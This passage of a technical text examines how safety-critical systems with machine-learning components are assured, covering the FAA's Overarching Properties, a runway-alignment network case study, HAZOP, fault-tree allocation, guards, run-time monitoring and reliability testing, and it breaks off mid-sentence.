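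Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who helped to write SACE, dismiss some of Leveson's criticisms in *Safety Cases* as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only after finishing the design. But they take confirmation bias seriously and describe the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. They found many favourable opinions and detailed anecdotes but hardly any systematic studies of whether other safety work would be a better use of the effort. A controlled comparison would require assuring the same system twice by different methods, and they doubt that many managers would pay for it.

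## Three properties for approving aircraft systems

The FAA has sponsored work on a much shorter list than the 71 objectives in DO-178C. The proposed list has three characteristics, called the Overarching Properties, and any product with all three would be fit to install on an aircraft.

The work began at an FAA workshop in December 2015, according to *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), the NASA report that defines the properties. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, gives the date as December 2005, but this must be a slip, because it places the follow-up meetings in April and July 2016. The group presented its properties to the public in September 2016, to a mixture of anger and enthusiasm, and settled the present wording in April 2019.

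### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The definitions are:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

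The group avoided familiar words such as "requirement" and "verification" because people tend to ignore the definition of a word they think they know. The unfamiliar phrases have these meanings:

- Desired behaviour means the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that come from the safety assessment and from regulations.
- Defined intended behaviour is the record of the desired behaviour, typically a set of requirements.
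- The implementation is the hardware or software for which someone seeks approval. It must have bounded and well-defined interfaces.
- Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions, both outside the system and inside it.
- An unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment, in which engineers identify and classify failure conditions and show that the implementation meets the resulting safety objectives.
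- A failure condition is a condition that affects the aircraft or its occupants and that failures or errors cause or contribute to.

A product can lack any one of the properties while having the other two. Suppose an inspection company needs its underwater vehicle to surface when the battery falls to 15 per cent. If an engineer mistakenly writes down 5 per cent, and the vehicle surfaces at 5 per cent, it lacks only intent. If the engineer writes down 15 per cent, but the gauge reads too high in cold water and the vehicle surfaces at 8 per cent, it lacks only correctness.

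An example in which only innocuity fails is harder to construct. Suppose the record is right and the vehicle surfaces on time, but its software still contains a test routine from an earlier model that can start the thrusters while the vehicle is charging. The safety assessment allows divers to clean the hull during charging because none of the recorded functions uses the thrusters then, but the routine makes that assessment wrong. If the record had explicitly banned running the thrusters during charging, the routine would have violated correctness instead.

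Innocuity matters most when developers reuse existing items, which often do more than the new product needs. It also adds a check on "derived requirements", which come from design decisions and don't trace back to a higher-level requirement.

### Why they are not ordinary system properties

Unlike robustness and availability, which describe how a machine behaves, the Overarching Properties compare the finished machine with what people wanted, what they wrote down and what they assumed when they assessed its safety. For example, testing the underwater vehicle alone could not show that the company wanted 15 per cent rather than 5.

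Daw and Holloway object to engineers who treat the three properties as another name for qualities such as robustness or explainability. A system can be robust without doing what anyone intended. They instead apply the three properties to such qualities. For availability, the developer writes the required level into the requirements (intent), shows through development and testing that the system achieves it (correctness), and monitors the system for unintended behaviour that could undermine availability (innocuity). Evidence can also come from the developer's process, such as one that catches errors at every stage.

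Holloway acknowledges that nobody has proved the three properties sufficient. Since 2016, supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and nobody had done so by 2019. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the desired behaviour already includes everything that the stakeholders, regulators and safety assessment call for, so almost any flaw means, by definition, that a property is missing.

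The more likely gaps are in two assumptions that a developer must state but doesn't have to justify. One is that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need. The other is that the safety assessment is a separate job that the properties don't cover. The protection system at Moerdijk could have had all three properties and still failed to prevent the explosion, because the people who assessed the plant's safety were wrong about the chemistry.

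### From fixed criteria to arguments

The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 writing criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. It tried criteria for the product itself and criteria for the developer's processes. In the summer of 2018, results from case studies by RESSAC, a European research project, exposed deficiencies in both approaches. Holloway does not describe them. The group published the properties without criteria and began working on a different method, in which the developer has to argue explicitly that the product has them.

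Daw and Holloway later explained why checklists work poorly for new technology. With a mature technology, the developer and the authority start from agreed objectives and negotiate only how to meet them, but with a new one, the developer must also propose and justify the objectives. This gives developers more freedom but makes the reviewer's job harder, and two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same argument. In 2019 Holloway thought it was too soon to know whether reviewers could judge such arguments well enough in practice. Developers who prefer DO-178C can keep using it, because the group intended the properties as an additional route to approval.

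### A neural network that finds the runway centre line

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway centre line after touchdown. The researchers work for General Electric's successor companies. The FAA sponsored and published their July 2026 report, but it is research and carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

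Such a system could help to land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated. Paul and colleagues consider one version that a human can override and another with no human supervision. They assign both to Design Assurance Level A, the strictest level, because a failure could be catastrophic. The system works in four steps:

1. Cameras on the nose, left wing and right wing photograph the runway, and each camera unit reduces its picture to a simpler form.
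2. Each camera feeds its own runway perception subsystem. An input filter blocks pictures that are too unlike the training data. For the rest, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between the aircraft and the line.
3. The flight management system takes the three pairs of estimates and decides how to correct the aircraft's path.
4. The autopilot carries out the correction.

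The researchers used an existing public dataset and network. The pictures came from a flight simulator and showed one runway from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B. After cropping and shrinking, each picture was a grid of 8 by 16 grey values. The main network was trained on 179,327 pictures taken in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. The table compares it with a network trained only on morning pictures. The score combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so lower is better.

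| Test pictures | Trained on all four conditions | Trained on morning only |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Overcast | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Night | 15.7 | 103.4 |

Paul and colleagues cite the main network's scores as an example of its ability to generalise across diverse conditions. That seems generous, since the network had trained on all four conditions and every test picture showed the same simulated runway. Its score was four to six times worse at night than in the other conditions. A safety engineer would need to know how many metres off the estimates can be, and how often, but a single combined score doesn't provide either. The data also contain no pictures from the nose or the left wing, where two of the three cameras would be.

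### Failure conditions and requirements

The researchers identified failure conditions at three levels and classified them all as catastrophic. They present the list as illustrative and not exhaustive.

| Level | Estimates or steering lost | Estimates or steering wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | AARA-FC-01: loss of lateral steering | AARA-FC-02: incorrect lateral steering |
| Perception subsystems | RPS-FC-01: no correction data from any of the three | RPS-FC-02: hazardously misleading corrections |
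| Neural network | ANN-FC-1.2: the filter blocks unfamiliar pictures, so the network produces nothing | ANN-FC-1.1: the network misreads a slightly distorted picture |

The bottom row involves a trade-off, because a stricter filter prevents more wrong estimates but also blocks more pictures, for instance after a mechanic recalibrates a camera. So a stricter filter alone can't make the system safe.

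A network can also give a wrong estimate for an ordinary picture it has not seen before. Engineers accept this as normal for a learned component, and it would not necessarily count as a failure in conventional software terms. Paul and colleagues count any behaviour of the network as a failure condition if it can lead to a failure at a higher level.

The requirements have a similar hierarchy. At the system level, Sys-Req-01 requires the perception subsystem to determine the angle between the aircraft and runway centrelines during approach and landing. The high-level software requirement, HLR-Req-01, is that the network must determine this angle whenever it receives a filtered image.

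In conventional software, low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. A network learns its behaviour from data, so the low-level requirement here concerns the training data. Under LLR-Req-01, the developer must augment the data to cover every known way, apart from deliberate attacks, in which the input could vary and affect the network's output in foreseeable conditions. Augmenting the data means adding altered copies of pictures, such as tilted or noisy ones. LLR-Req-01 is a derived requirement, which the researchers wrote in response to a failure condition.

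Under the last requirement, FMS-Sys-01, the flight management system "shall announce a lateral position determination failure" when the values from all three perception subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

These requirements have obvious gaps. None of them requires the network to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, although the flight management system needs that estimate. Sys-Req-01 also sets no limit on the error in the angle, so a tester could not decide whether an estimate that is off by 3 degrees passes. For a real aircraft, these gaps alone would defeat the claim of intent, but the requirements are examples in a study of method, and Paul and colleagues explicitly leave the quality of LLR-Req-01 out of scope.

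### Recording the requirements in SADL

The researchers encoded the design, failure conditions and requirements in the Semantic Application Design Language (SADL), a restricted form of English for describing things and the relationships between them. With the text of the requirement left out, the entry for LLR-Req-01 reads:

```
LLR-Req-01 is a SoftwareLowLevelRequirement
  with description "..."
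  with requirementType functionalRequirement
  with architectureAllocation RPS-ANN
  with rd:derivedRequirement true.
```

According to *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), engineers use this encoding so that they can load the entries into a database called the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) and search for the requirements that mitigate a given hazard or satisfy a given higher-level requirement. The researchers also plan to generate diagrams of the safety argument from the same data.

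The SADL entry stores the requirement as ordinary text between quotation marks, whereas FRET turns requirements into formulas. A program can look up that LLR-Req-01 applies to the network, but it can't check whether the requirement makes sense.

The searches also work only if someone has entered the links. In the 2026 report, a table lists LLR-Req-01 as mitigating the misleading corrections of RPS-FC-02, but the published SADL entry omits this link, so a search for it would fail. The entry for the input filter also has the network's identifier. These are small mistakes in a research appendix, but in a real project they could hide a missing requirement or attach evidence to the wrong component.

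### The three arguments

Paul and colleagues give a separate argument for each property. Each argument rests on premises that the developer of a particular system must support with evidence.

The intent property requires the developer to show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The training data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples, and the network must not operate outside the scope the stakeholders wanted.

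For correctness, the developer shows that the training process was sound and that the component meets its requirements. The evidence comes from checking the network with a separate set of "qualification data", first after training and again once it is running on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute.

Innocuity needed a different approach. With ordinary software, a reviewer can look for code that serves no requirement and ask whether it is harmless. Nobody can reliably divide a neural network into parts that serve a requirement and parts that don't. The researchers therefore argue indirectly:

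- The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component.
- A requirement mitigates each of them, either within the component or in the system that receives its output.
- Therefore, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

The argument for innocuity is weak where it claims to cover "every" case, which Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote is hard to prove mathematically for non-deterministic systems in real-world environments. A table that matches hazards to requirements has the same weakness.

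The arguments also depend on several assumptions about the rest of the project:

- Existing standards, or separate arguments from the Overarching Properties, cover the conventional hardware and software.
- Pictures go through identical processing during training, qualification and flight, and other engineers verify that processing separately.
- Other engineers verify that the flight management system meets its requirements. To argue for innocuity, the network's developer only has to show that adequate requirements exist.
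- The training team does not use the qualification data, and the qualification team does not use the training data. Otherwise, the developers could tune the network to pass the test.

### From a hazard to its evidence

An aircraft can veer away from the centre line after landing (failure condition AARA-FC-02) if its perception subsystems supply misleading corrections (RPS-FC-02). A network can cause those misleading corrections by misreading a slightly tilted image (ANN-FC-1.1). The engineers wrote LLR-Req-01 to mitigate the network's failure.

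Evidence for LLR-Req-01 would be a list of the known variations and a record of the training pictures that cover each one. This would show that the developer had met the requirement, but the network might still misread tilted pictures after training on thousands of them. The developer would also need to test the network on tilted pictures from the qualification data, with a limit on the acceptable error. The report contains neither kind of evidence. Its test results are broken down only by lighting, so the hazard can be traced to the requirement but not to evidence that the network handles tilted pictures.

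FMS-Sys-01 is meant to catch the errors that remain. A single network can't detect its own wrong estimate for an ordinary picture, but disagreement among three networks can reveal one. As written, though, the requirement offers limited protection. It doesn't specify how far two estimates must differ to count as disagreeing, or how long a cycle lasts. If a cycle lasts one second, an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in the ten cycles before the announcement. In the version without human supervision, the announcement has no effect unless another requirement makes the aircraft respond to it.

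A more serious problem is that three networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, perhaps on a wet runway at night. Their estimates would then agree, and the flight management system would announce nothing. Paul and colleagues describe redundancy as a simple example of a safeguard and note that there are others. A developer who relied on redundancy would need evidence that the three networks rarely fail together.

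### The battery-health monitor

The same team first tried the approach on a less dangerous system. An aircraft's flight data recorder can have a backup battery that keeps it running for several minutes after the main power fails. In the 2023 design, one neural network estimates the battery's long-term health and another estimates its remaining charge, so that mechanics can service the battery less often. The researchers assigned the system to Level D, which covers systems whose failure would have minor consequences.

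The battery monitor's main health requirement was much easier to test than those for the runway system. BHM-HLR-01 states that the monitor must call for maintenance when the battery's health is below 70 per cent, with a tolerance of 1 per cent. The difficulty was the data, which came from a NASA laboratory that had repeatedly charged and discharged four lithium-ion batteries. The researchers trained the health network on three of these and the charge network on only one. A backup battery on an aircraft probably spends most of its life fully charged and idle, so it may age differently.

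Daw and Holloway report that the team established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data did not fully represent real use. They present this as a success for the method, which had identified a gap in the evidence. That is reasonable, because good scores on the laboratory batteries could easily have hidden the problem.

The result for innocuity is harder to interpret. The team could identify ways the monitor might fail and write requirements to deal with them without representative battery data. But in the 2023 version of the argument, a component has innocuity only if it also has correctness, since a requirement prevents harm only when the component meets it. Daw and Holloway do not explain how the team established innocuity without fully demonstrating correctness. It is safer to conclude that the team had planned for the known failures than that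 the monitor was harmless.

The 2023 version of this argument relied entirely on the component's own requirements to mitigate its failures. For the runway system, however, the researchers realised that no requirement on the network could reliably prevent a wrong estimate for an ordinary runway picture. They therefore changed the argument to allow requirements on the receiving system to count as well.

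### Are the properties too abstract?

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the three properties "too abstract to constitute an actionable and complete means of compliance". On this view, the properties need refining before developers can apply them, and refining them could be an opportunity to write a more specific set for machine learning.

Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the same properties apply to technologies that existing standards don't cover. They list case studies of drones, code-generating tools and systems with learned components, and conclude that real and realistic projects are using the properties successfully.

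The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Daw and Holloway also expect developers to work out specific objectives for each new technology. They still disagree about whether developers should do this afresh for each product or the industry should first agree on a more detailed list. The runway system illustrates the risk of leaving the objectives to the developer. Under its arguments, the requirements must be correct and complete, but the example requirements omit the distance from the centre line and set no limit on the error.

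The case studies show that engineers can find real gaps by organising their reasoning around the properties, but the studies provide little evidence that the method leads to safe approvals. One applied the properties to a system that already existed, and the battery study fell short on two of the three. Daw and Holloway do not describe any case in which an authority approved a product for use based on such an argument. Paul and colleagues still list several basic problems as unsolved, including how to define an abnormal picture for the input filter and how to test efficiently whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions.

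## Turning system requirements into requirements for components

The example requirements for the runway system set no limit on the error in the network's angle. To set one, engineers have to work backwards from how often the aircraft may leave the runway to how often a bad angle would cause that. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues describe how to work backwards from the four mission properties to a maximum failure probability for the component that recognises pipelines.

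### Finding the ways a property can fail

The procedure begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry of the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps. A team of experts divides the system into elements and the flows between them. The team then combines each element or flow with guide words such as "no", "more", "part of" and "late" to suggest ways it could deviate from the design. For example, applying "no" to the pictures that pass from the camera to the recogniser suggests a blank feed. For each deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and countermeasures.

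Both groups studied the same vehicle. The table gives some of their results.

| Where | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera to recogniser | No data | Sensor briefly stops sending | Erratic path | Acoustic guidance, or a route planned in advance |
| Recogniser to path planner | Wrong value | Misclassification | Erratic path, unsafe distance, collision, failed inspection | Acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for critical objects, more distance when uncertain |
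| Labelling of training pictures | Wrong label | Human error | Low accuracy | Checks on the labels |

The last row concerns the development of the network, where the usual guide words did not fit well. Qi and colleagues redefined some of them and added others, such as "incapable" for data that nobody can label. They call low accuracy a latent hazard because it cannot cause harm until the network is running in a vehicle. They suggest connecting latent hazards to hazards at sea by matching their guide words, but acknowledge that experts choose these words subjectively and that the matching works only if the words are identical.

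HAZOP assumes that hazards arise from deviations from what the designers intended, so it is less suited to cases where every part works as intended. An example is a vehicle that backs into an oil rig while keeping its distance from an object it cannot identify.

Countermeasures can become new safety properties, so Dong and colleagues repeat the HAZOP study until the list of properties stops changing. One countermeasure, as Qi and colleagues word it, is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", but a HAZOP study cannot determine the value of X.

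### Allocating a probability to each component

Engineers can calculate X with a fault tree. They first write out how a cause in the HAZOP table leads to a consequence, one event at a time. For the underwater vehicle, a chain might run from a misclassified pipeline to a gap in the map, then to a route that passes too close, and then to the loss of the safe distance. That last event is the top of the tree, and the component failures at the bottom are its basic events. Where chains meet, the engineers add an OR gate if any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, or an AND gate if all of them have to happen.

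Engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from the probabilities of the basic events, or they can start with a tolerable probability for the top event and divide it among the basic events. There are many ways to divide it, so Dong and colleagues expect several rounds of trial calculations, with retraining or redesign whenever a component cannot meet its share.

They set no numerical target for the top of the tree. They would have liked to base one on the human divers and remote operators who do such inspections now, but data on how often these people fail are lacking. Applying French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, would require the same kind of data. Another principle, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. It requires no data on divers,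 but it doesn't help decide how often a vehicle may damage a pipeline.

An invented calculation shows how the allocation works. Suppose the vehicle may lose its safe distance on at most 1 mission in 1,000, or 0.001. Causes unrelated to recognition, such as thruster faults, take up 0.0004 of this. A recognition error matters only if the sonar also misses the pipeline, which it does for 2 per cent of recognition errors. If r is the share of missions with a recognition error, then:

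0.0004 + 0.02 × r ≤ 0.001, so r ≤ 0.03

The recogniser may therefore err on 3 per cent of missions.

The sonar's 2 per cent miss rate would probably come from trials of the sonar alone. Using it here assumes that the sonar is no more likely to miss a pipeline when the recogniser makes an error, but silty water can make both fail. Suppose that 5 per cent of missions meet very silty water, and that the sonar misses the pipeline on 40 per cent of these and on no others. Its overall miss rate is still 2 per cent. But if half of all recognition errors happen in very silty water, the sonar misses the pipeline in 20 per cent of the cases where the recogniser is wrong, and the limit on recognition errors falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A vehicle whose recogniser was built to the 3 per cent limit would lose its safe distance on more than 6 missions in 1,000.

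The calculation depends on assuming, at the AND gate, that recognition errors and sonar misses are independent. Adding the probabilities of the two causes at the OR gate needed no such assumption, because the probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

### From a mission to a single picture

A limit of 3 per cent of missions is still of little use to the person training the network, who measures errors per picture. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes this last conversion for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The fault tree allows the system to miss a sign on 2 taxi operations in 10,000. The network has time to examine 12 pictures, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails if the network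 misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one picture, and the misses are independent:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This stays within the target for p up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one picture in ten would fail on about 1 taxi operation in 20,000.

Here the assumption is that misses in successive pictures are independent, but one cause can spoil all the pictures, as silt can for the underwater vehicle. If low sun hid the sign in all 12 pictures on 1 taxi operation in 1,000, the system would fail five times as often as the target allows. The average miss rate per picture would rise by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the problem would barely show up in a test of p.

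Pai also departs from normal practice by including a learned component in the fault tree. Aviation engineers usually leave software out because programming errors aren't random, and control those errors through a rigorous development process. A trained network isn't random either, since it always gives the same output for the same image. But Pai reasons that the images arrive at random, so wrong outputs have a long-run frequency that engineers can treat like the failure rate of a part. That frequency depends on which images the aircraft encounters, so a figure from one airport may not hold at another.

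### Tracing a requirement to a lane detector

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to trace a requirement on a whole car down to a neural network. The car keeps itself in the centre of a highway lane at 31 metres per second. A camera feeds a network that detects lane markings, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. The table shows the main requirements at each level. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, recall is the share of real markings that the network detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

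| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay in the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | No error above 0.66 m in the sideways position for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; no extrapolation from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | The same 0.66 m tolerance for the left and right markings; a 30 cm threshold to exclude debris and worn paint; fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
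| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared error below 0.66 m |

The upper steps are fairly easy to follow. A 1.8-metre car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so a limit of 0.66 metres is at least plausible. The limits on consecutive frames are also sensible, because the tracker can bridge a short gap and only a sustained error would take the car out of its lane. To express such limits, Shahbeigi and colleagues added fields to FRET for a metric, a threshold, a number of inputs, a failure probability and a confidence level.

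The accuracy requirement can't be fully traced back to the system requirements. The researchers assumed that errors tend to persist, so they increased the failure rate by 5 per cent with each frame. They calculated that the network needs an accuracy of 0.973, or errors in at most 2.7 per cent of frames, to keep the probability of 143 bad frames below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They then chose 0.889 "in practice", which allows about four times as many errors, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of validation. Their traceability table lists a justification for this step, but a reviewer can't check it because they don't identify the safeguards or say how many errors each one would compensate for.

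The 2.7 per cent is hard to interpret. It comes from multiplying 143 failure probabilities, each 5 per cent higher than the one before, so the values exceed 1 after about 75 frames, which is impossible for a probability. This mistake makes the limit stricter, so it errs on the side of safety. But the calculation of the limit on frames without a detection treats frames as independent, so the two limits rest on incompatible assumptions about the same camera. The researchers then combined both limits to get the figures for recall and precision, so those figures also depend on the 2.7 per cent that had been set aside for accuracy.

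The last requirement has a simpler fault. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, not metres. A network that always placed both markings 0.8 metres too far to the left would pass with a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres, even though it exceeded the 0.66-metre tolerance in every frame.

The vehicle and perception requirements apply in all the conditions the car is designed for, but the network's figures apply to only one set of those conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues plan to repeat the network requirements for other sets, such as rain, until they cover all the conditions that are relevant to the network.

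*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey, found few concrete solutions for tracing requirements to learned components. It favours "satisfaction arguments", which explain why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level one. In a safety case, this would be a side claim. For the accuracy step, it would have to identify the other safeguards and show that they catch the extra errors. Writing a satisfaction argument for every link would be a lot of work. NHTSA's study of a generic lane-centring system, for example, began with 5 vehicle safety goals and ended with 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

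The survey also cautions that high recall does not by itself make a system safe. A network could miss 9 per cent of markings in scattered frames and do no harm, or miss the same number in one long tunnel. *Perception contracts* avoid such averages. As *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines them, a contract gives a set of permitted outputs for each true state of the system, and has to meet two conditions:

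- The real outputs fall within the permitted sets, over at least a stated part of the operating environment.
- The system stays safe whichever permitted output the controller receives.

For lane centring, the contract could allow the network a large error when the car is in the middle of the lane and a small one near the edge. Engineers can use a model of the car and its controller to prove that the car stays in its lane if the network meets this contract. They still need evidence that the network does meet it, but the contract makes clear what that evidence has to show.

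### Guards

If the recogniser can't meet its allowance, the developer can surround it with guards, simpler devices that detect trouble and trigger a recovery action. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three types:

- Environment guards check for conditions in which the learned component performs badly. The underwater vehicle could carry a meter that measures silt in the water.
- Health guards check the component itself. One method alters the parts of a picture that most influenced the label and counts how often the label stays the same.
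- Behaviour guards check the inputs and outputs against known limits. A pipeline that appears to jump 5 metres sideways between two pictures is probably an error.

The recovery action can be to change course, slow down, stop temporarily or abandon the mission. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their template, because the developer needs more confidence in the guards than in the recogniser and can get that confidence from conventional testing and analysis.

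The silty-water figures show how far a guard can relax the requirement on the recogniser. Suppose the silt meter sends the vehicle to the surface on nine silty missions out of ten, and recognition errors are no more common on the mission it misses than on the others. Nine-tenths of the recognition errors in silty water then no longer matter, and the recogniser's allowed error rate goes back up from 0.3 to 3 per cent. In exchange, the developer has to show that the meter works, that surfacing is safe when there may be boats overhead, and that the customer can accept losing 4.5 per cent of missions. These are easier to show than that a network can recognise pipelines through silt.

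Aviation has a formal version of this exchange. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that a designer can assign the strictest assurance level, A, to a simple monitor and only level C to the complex function that it checks. For a learned function with a backup, this is acceptable only if:

- the learned function itself meets at least level C
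- the monitor correctly detects all its failures under all operating conditions
- no failure of the learned function can disable the monitor.

Fenn and colleagues think designers may be able to meet the last condition by keeping the two apart, but they doubt whether the other two are feasible. A monitor that cuts off bad outputs also leaves the aircraft without the function, so the design needs a backup. If the backup is less capable, switching to it at the wrong moment can itself be a hazard.

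The hardest errors for guards to catch are confident mistakes about ordinary pictures. For example, the water may be clear, the label may stay the same when the picture changes slightly, and the reported position may be plausible, but the pipeline is somewhere else. A simple rule that caught such errors would be a simple way of recognising pipelines, and the developer would hardly have needed a network. Many detectors of unfamiliar pictures are themselves learned, so they raise the same problem as the network. Guards can also share a weakness with the component, such as reliance on the same camera, and the fault tree then needs the same correction as for the sonar.

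### Deriving monitoring requirements from the safety case

Guards act within seconds, while safety performance indicators show over months whether the claims in the safety case still hold. Developers often choose what to monitor by judgement, or use whatever data the system already collects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, derive the monitoring requirements from the safety case instead. They go through the case element by element and list anything that could defeat it in service. For each challenge, they identify the evidence that would show it had occurred, then specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what level should trigger a response. Their example is object detection in a driverless car.

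| Claim | Challenge | Monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in service | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10 per cent above the rate in testing |
| The test cases cover the operating context | Real conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the tests |
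| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone has changed the vehicle | Reports of new sensors or processors | Any such report |
| The development process was sound | The car is running different software | Software version | An unapproved version |

Two of these monitors rely on record-keeping and need no new sensor. The method also gives a reason for each monitor, so a reviewer can look for claims that have no monitor.

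In the example, the detector did comfortably better in testing than required, so a rate 10 per cent higher is a warning but not yet a violation. After a trigger, the responsible organisation works out which parts of the safety case are affected. It may be able to rebut the challenge, for example by showing that other sensors still detect the pedestrians. Otherwise it has to act, perhaps by lowering the speed limit, keeping the cars out of certain places or taking the fleet off the road, and then revise the safety case to match.

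The first monitor in the table would be difficult to build because someone would have to find the missed pedestrians without the car's own log, for example by reviewing recorded video. It would also take several hundred recorded misses across a fleet to clearly distinguish a 10 per cent rise from chance variation.

In the invented fault tree for the underwater vehicle, the method would single out the claim that the sonar misses only 2 per cent of recognition errors. The challenge to this claim is that silt defeats both sensors, and the monitor would be the number of charted pipelines that both have missed. If recognition errors occurred on 3 per cent of missions, the operator would need about 500 missions to collect 15 errors. The sonar would probably miss none of these if its true miss rate were 2 per cent, but about three if it were 20 per cent, in which case the vehicle would have come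 too close to a pipeline about three times before the operator could tell the difference. Trials in a tank of silty water would settle the question before the vehicle goes near a real pipeline.

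## Reliability claims and the evidence for them

The invented fault tree for the underwater vehicle allows its recogniser to err on at most 3 per cent of missions. The developer has to show that the recogniser stays within this limit, which is a reliability claim. Reliability is the probability that a system operates without a specified failure for a stated period or number of demands, under a stated pattern of use.

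### Demands and operational profiles

A demand is an occasion when a system has to do its job. Each power cut is a demand on the vehicle's drop weight, and each picture is a demand on its recogniser. The failure probability per demand is the long-run share of demands on which the system would fail. For a system that works continuously, such as a thruster or a car, engineers usually count failures per hour or per mile instead.

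Developers have to decide carefully what counts as one demand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The paper counts each decision as a demand, but not each camera or lidar reading that feeds into it. A developer who counted the readings could report hundreds of successes for a single decision.

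The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations a system meets in use. Suppose the recogniser is wrong on 1 per cent of pictures in clear water and 20 per cent in silty water. On a coast where 5 per cent of pictures are silty, the recogniser's failure probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 2 per cent. In an estuary where 30 per cent are silty, it is 6.7 per cent. The network is the same in both places, so a failure probability is of little use without the operational profile it applies to.

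### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Suppose an underwater vehicle must surface within a minute when its battery falls to 15 per cent, and it does so in all 100,000 trials. It is extremely reliable at this task, but it is unsafe if it also surfaces when a boat is overhead. A collision would still be recorded as a success because the only criterion is surfacing on time.

Another vehicle has an oversensitive leak detector, which makes it abandon one mission in three. Each time, it drops its weight and floats up in an area closed to boats, where a crew collects it. The vehicle is unreliable, but it doesn't hurt anyone.

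A reliability figure supports a safety claim only when the specified failure matters for safety, such as hitting a boat. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the statistics are the same whether or not the failure matters for safety. Harmful failures are usually much rarer than other failures, so they take more testing to measure.

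### How many tests without a failure

The simplest evidence for reliability is a long test in which nothing goes wrong. Let p be the highest acceptable failure probability per demand. A system that fails with probability p passes one demand with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse system is even less likely to pass them all. The tester wants this chance of passing to be small, at most 1 − C, where C is the required confidence:

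(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the length of the test:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001 and 95 per cent confidence, n is 2.99573 divided by 0.000100005, which rounds up to 29,956 demands. At this confidence level, n is approximately 3/p.

Showing that the recogniser meets its limit of errors in 3 per cent of missions would take only 99 missions without an error. Showing that the vehicle meets its overall limit of one loss of safe distance in 1,000 missions would take 2,995 missions without a loss, or more than eight years of testing at one mission a day.

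Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a system that was not good enough would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

One failure ends this test. A tester who wants to allow one failure can run a longer test of about 47,400 demands, but has to decide this before testing starts. Extending a failed test until the results look acceptable gives unreliable systems extra chances to pass.

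The formula also depends on several assumptions:

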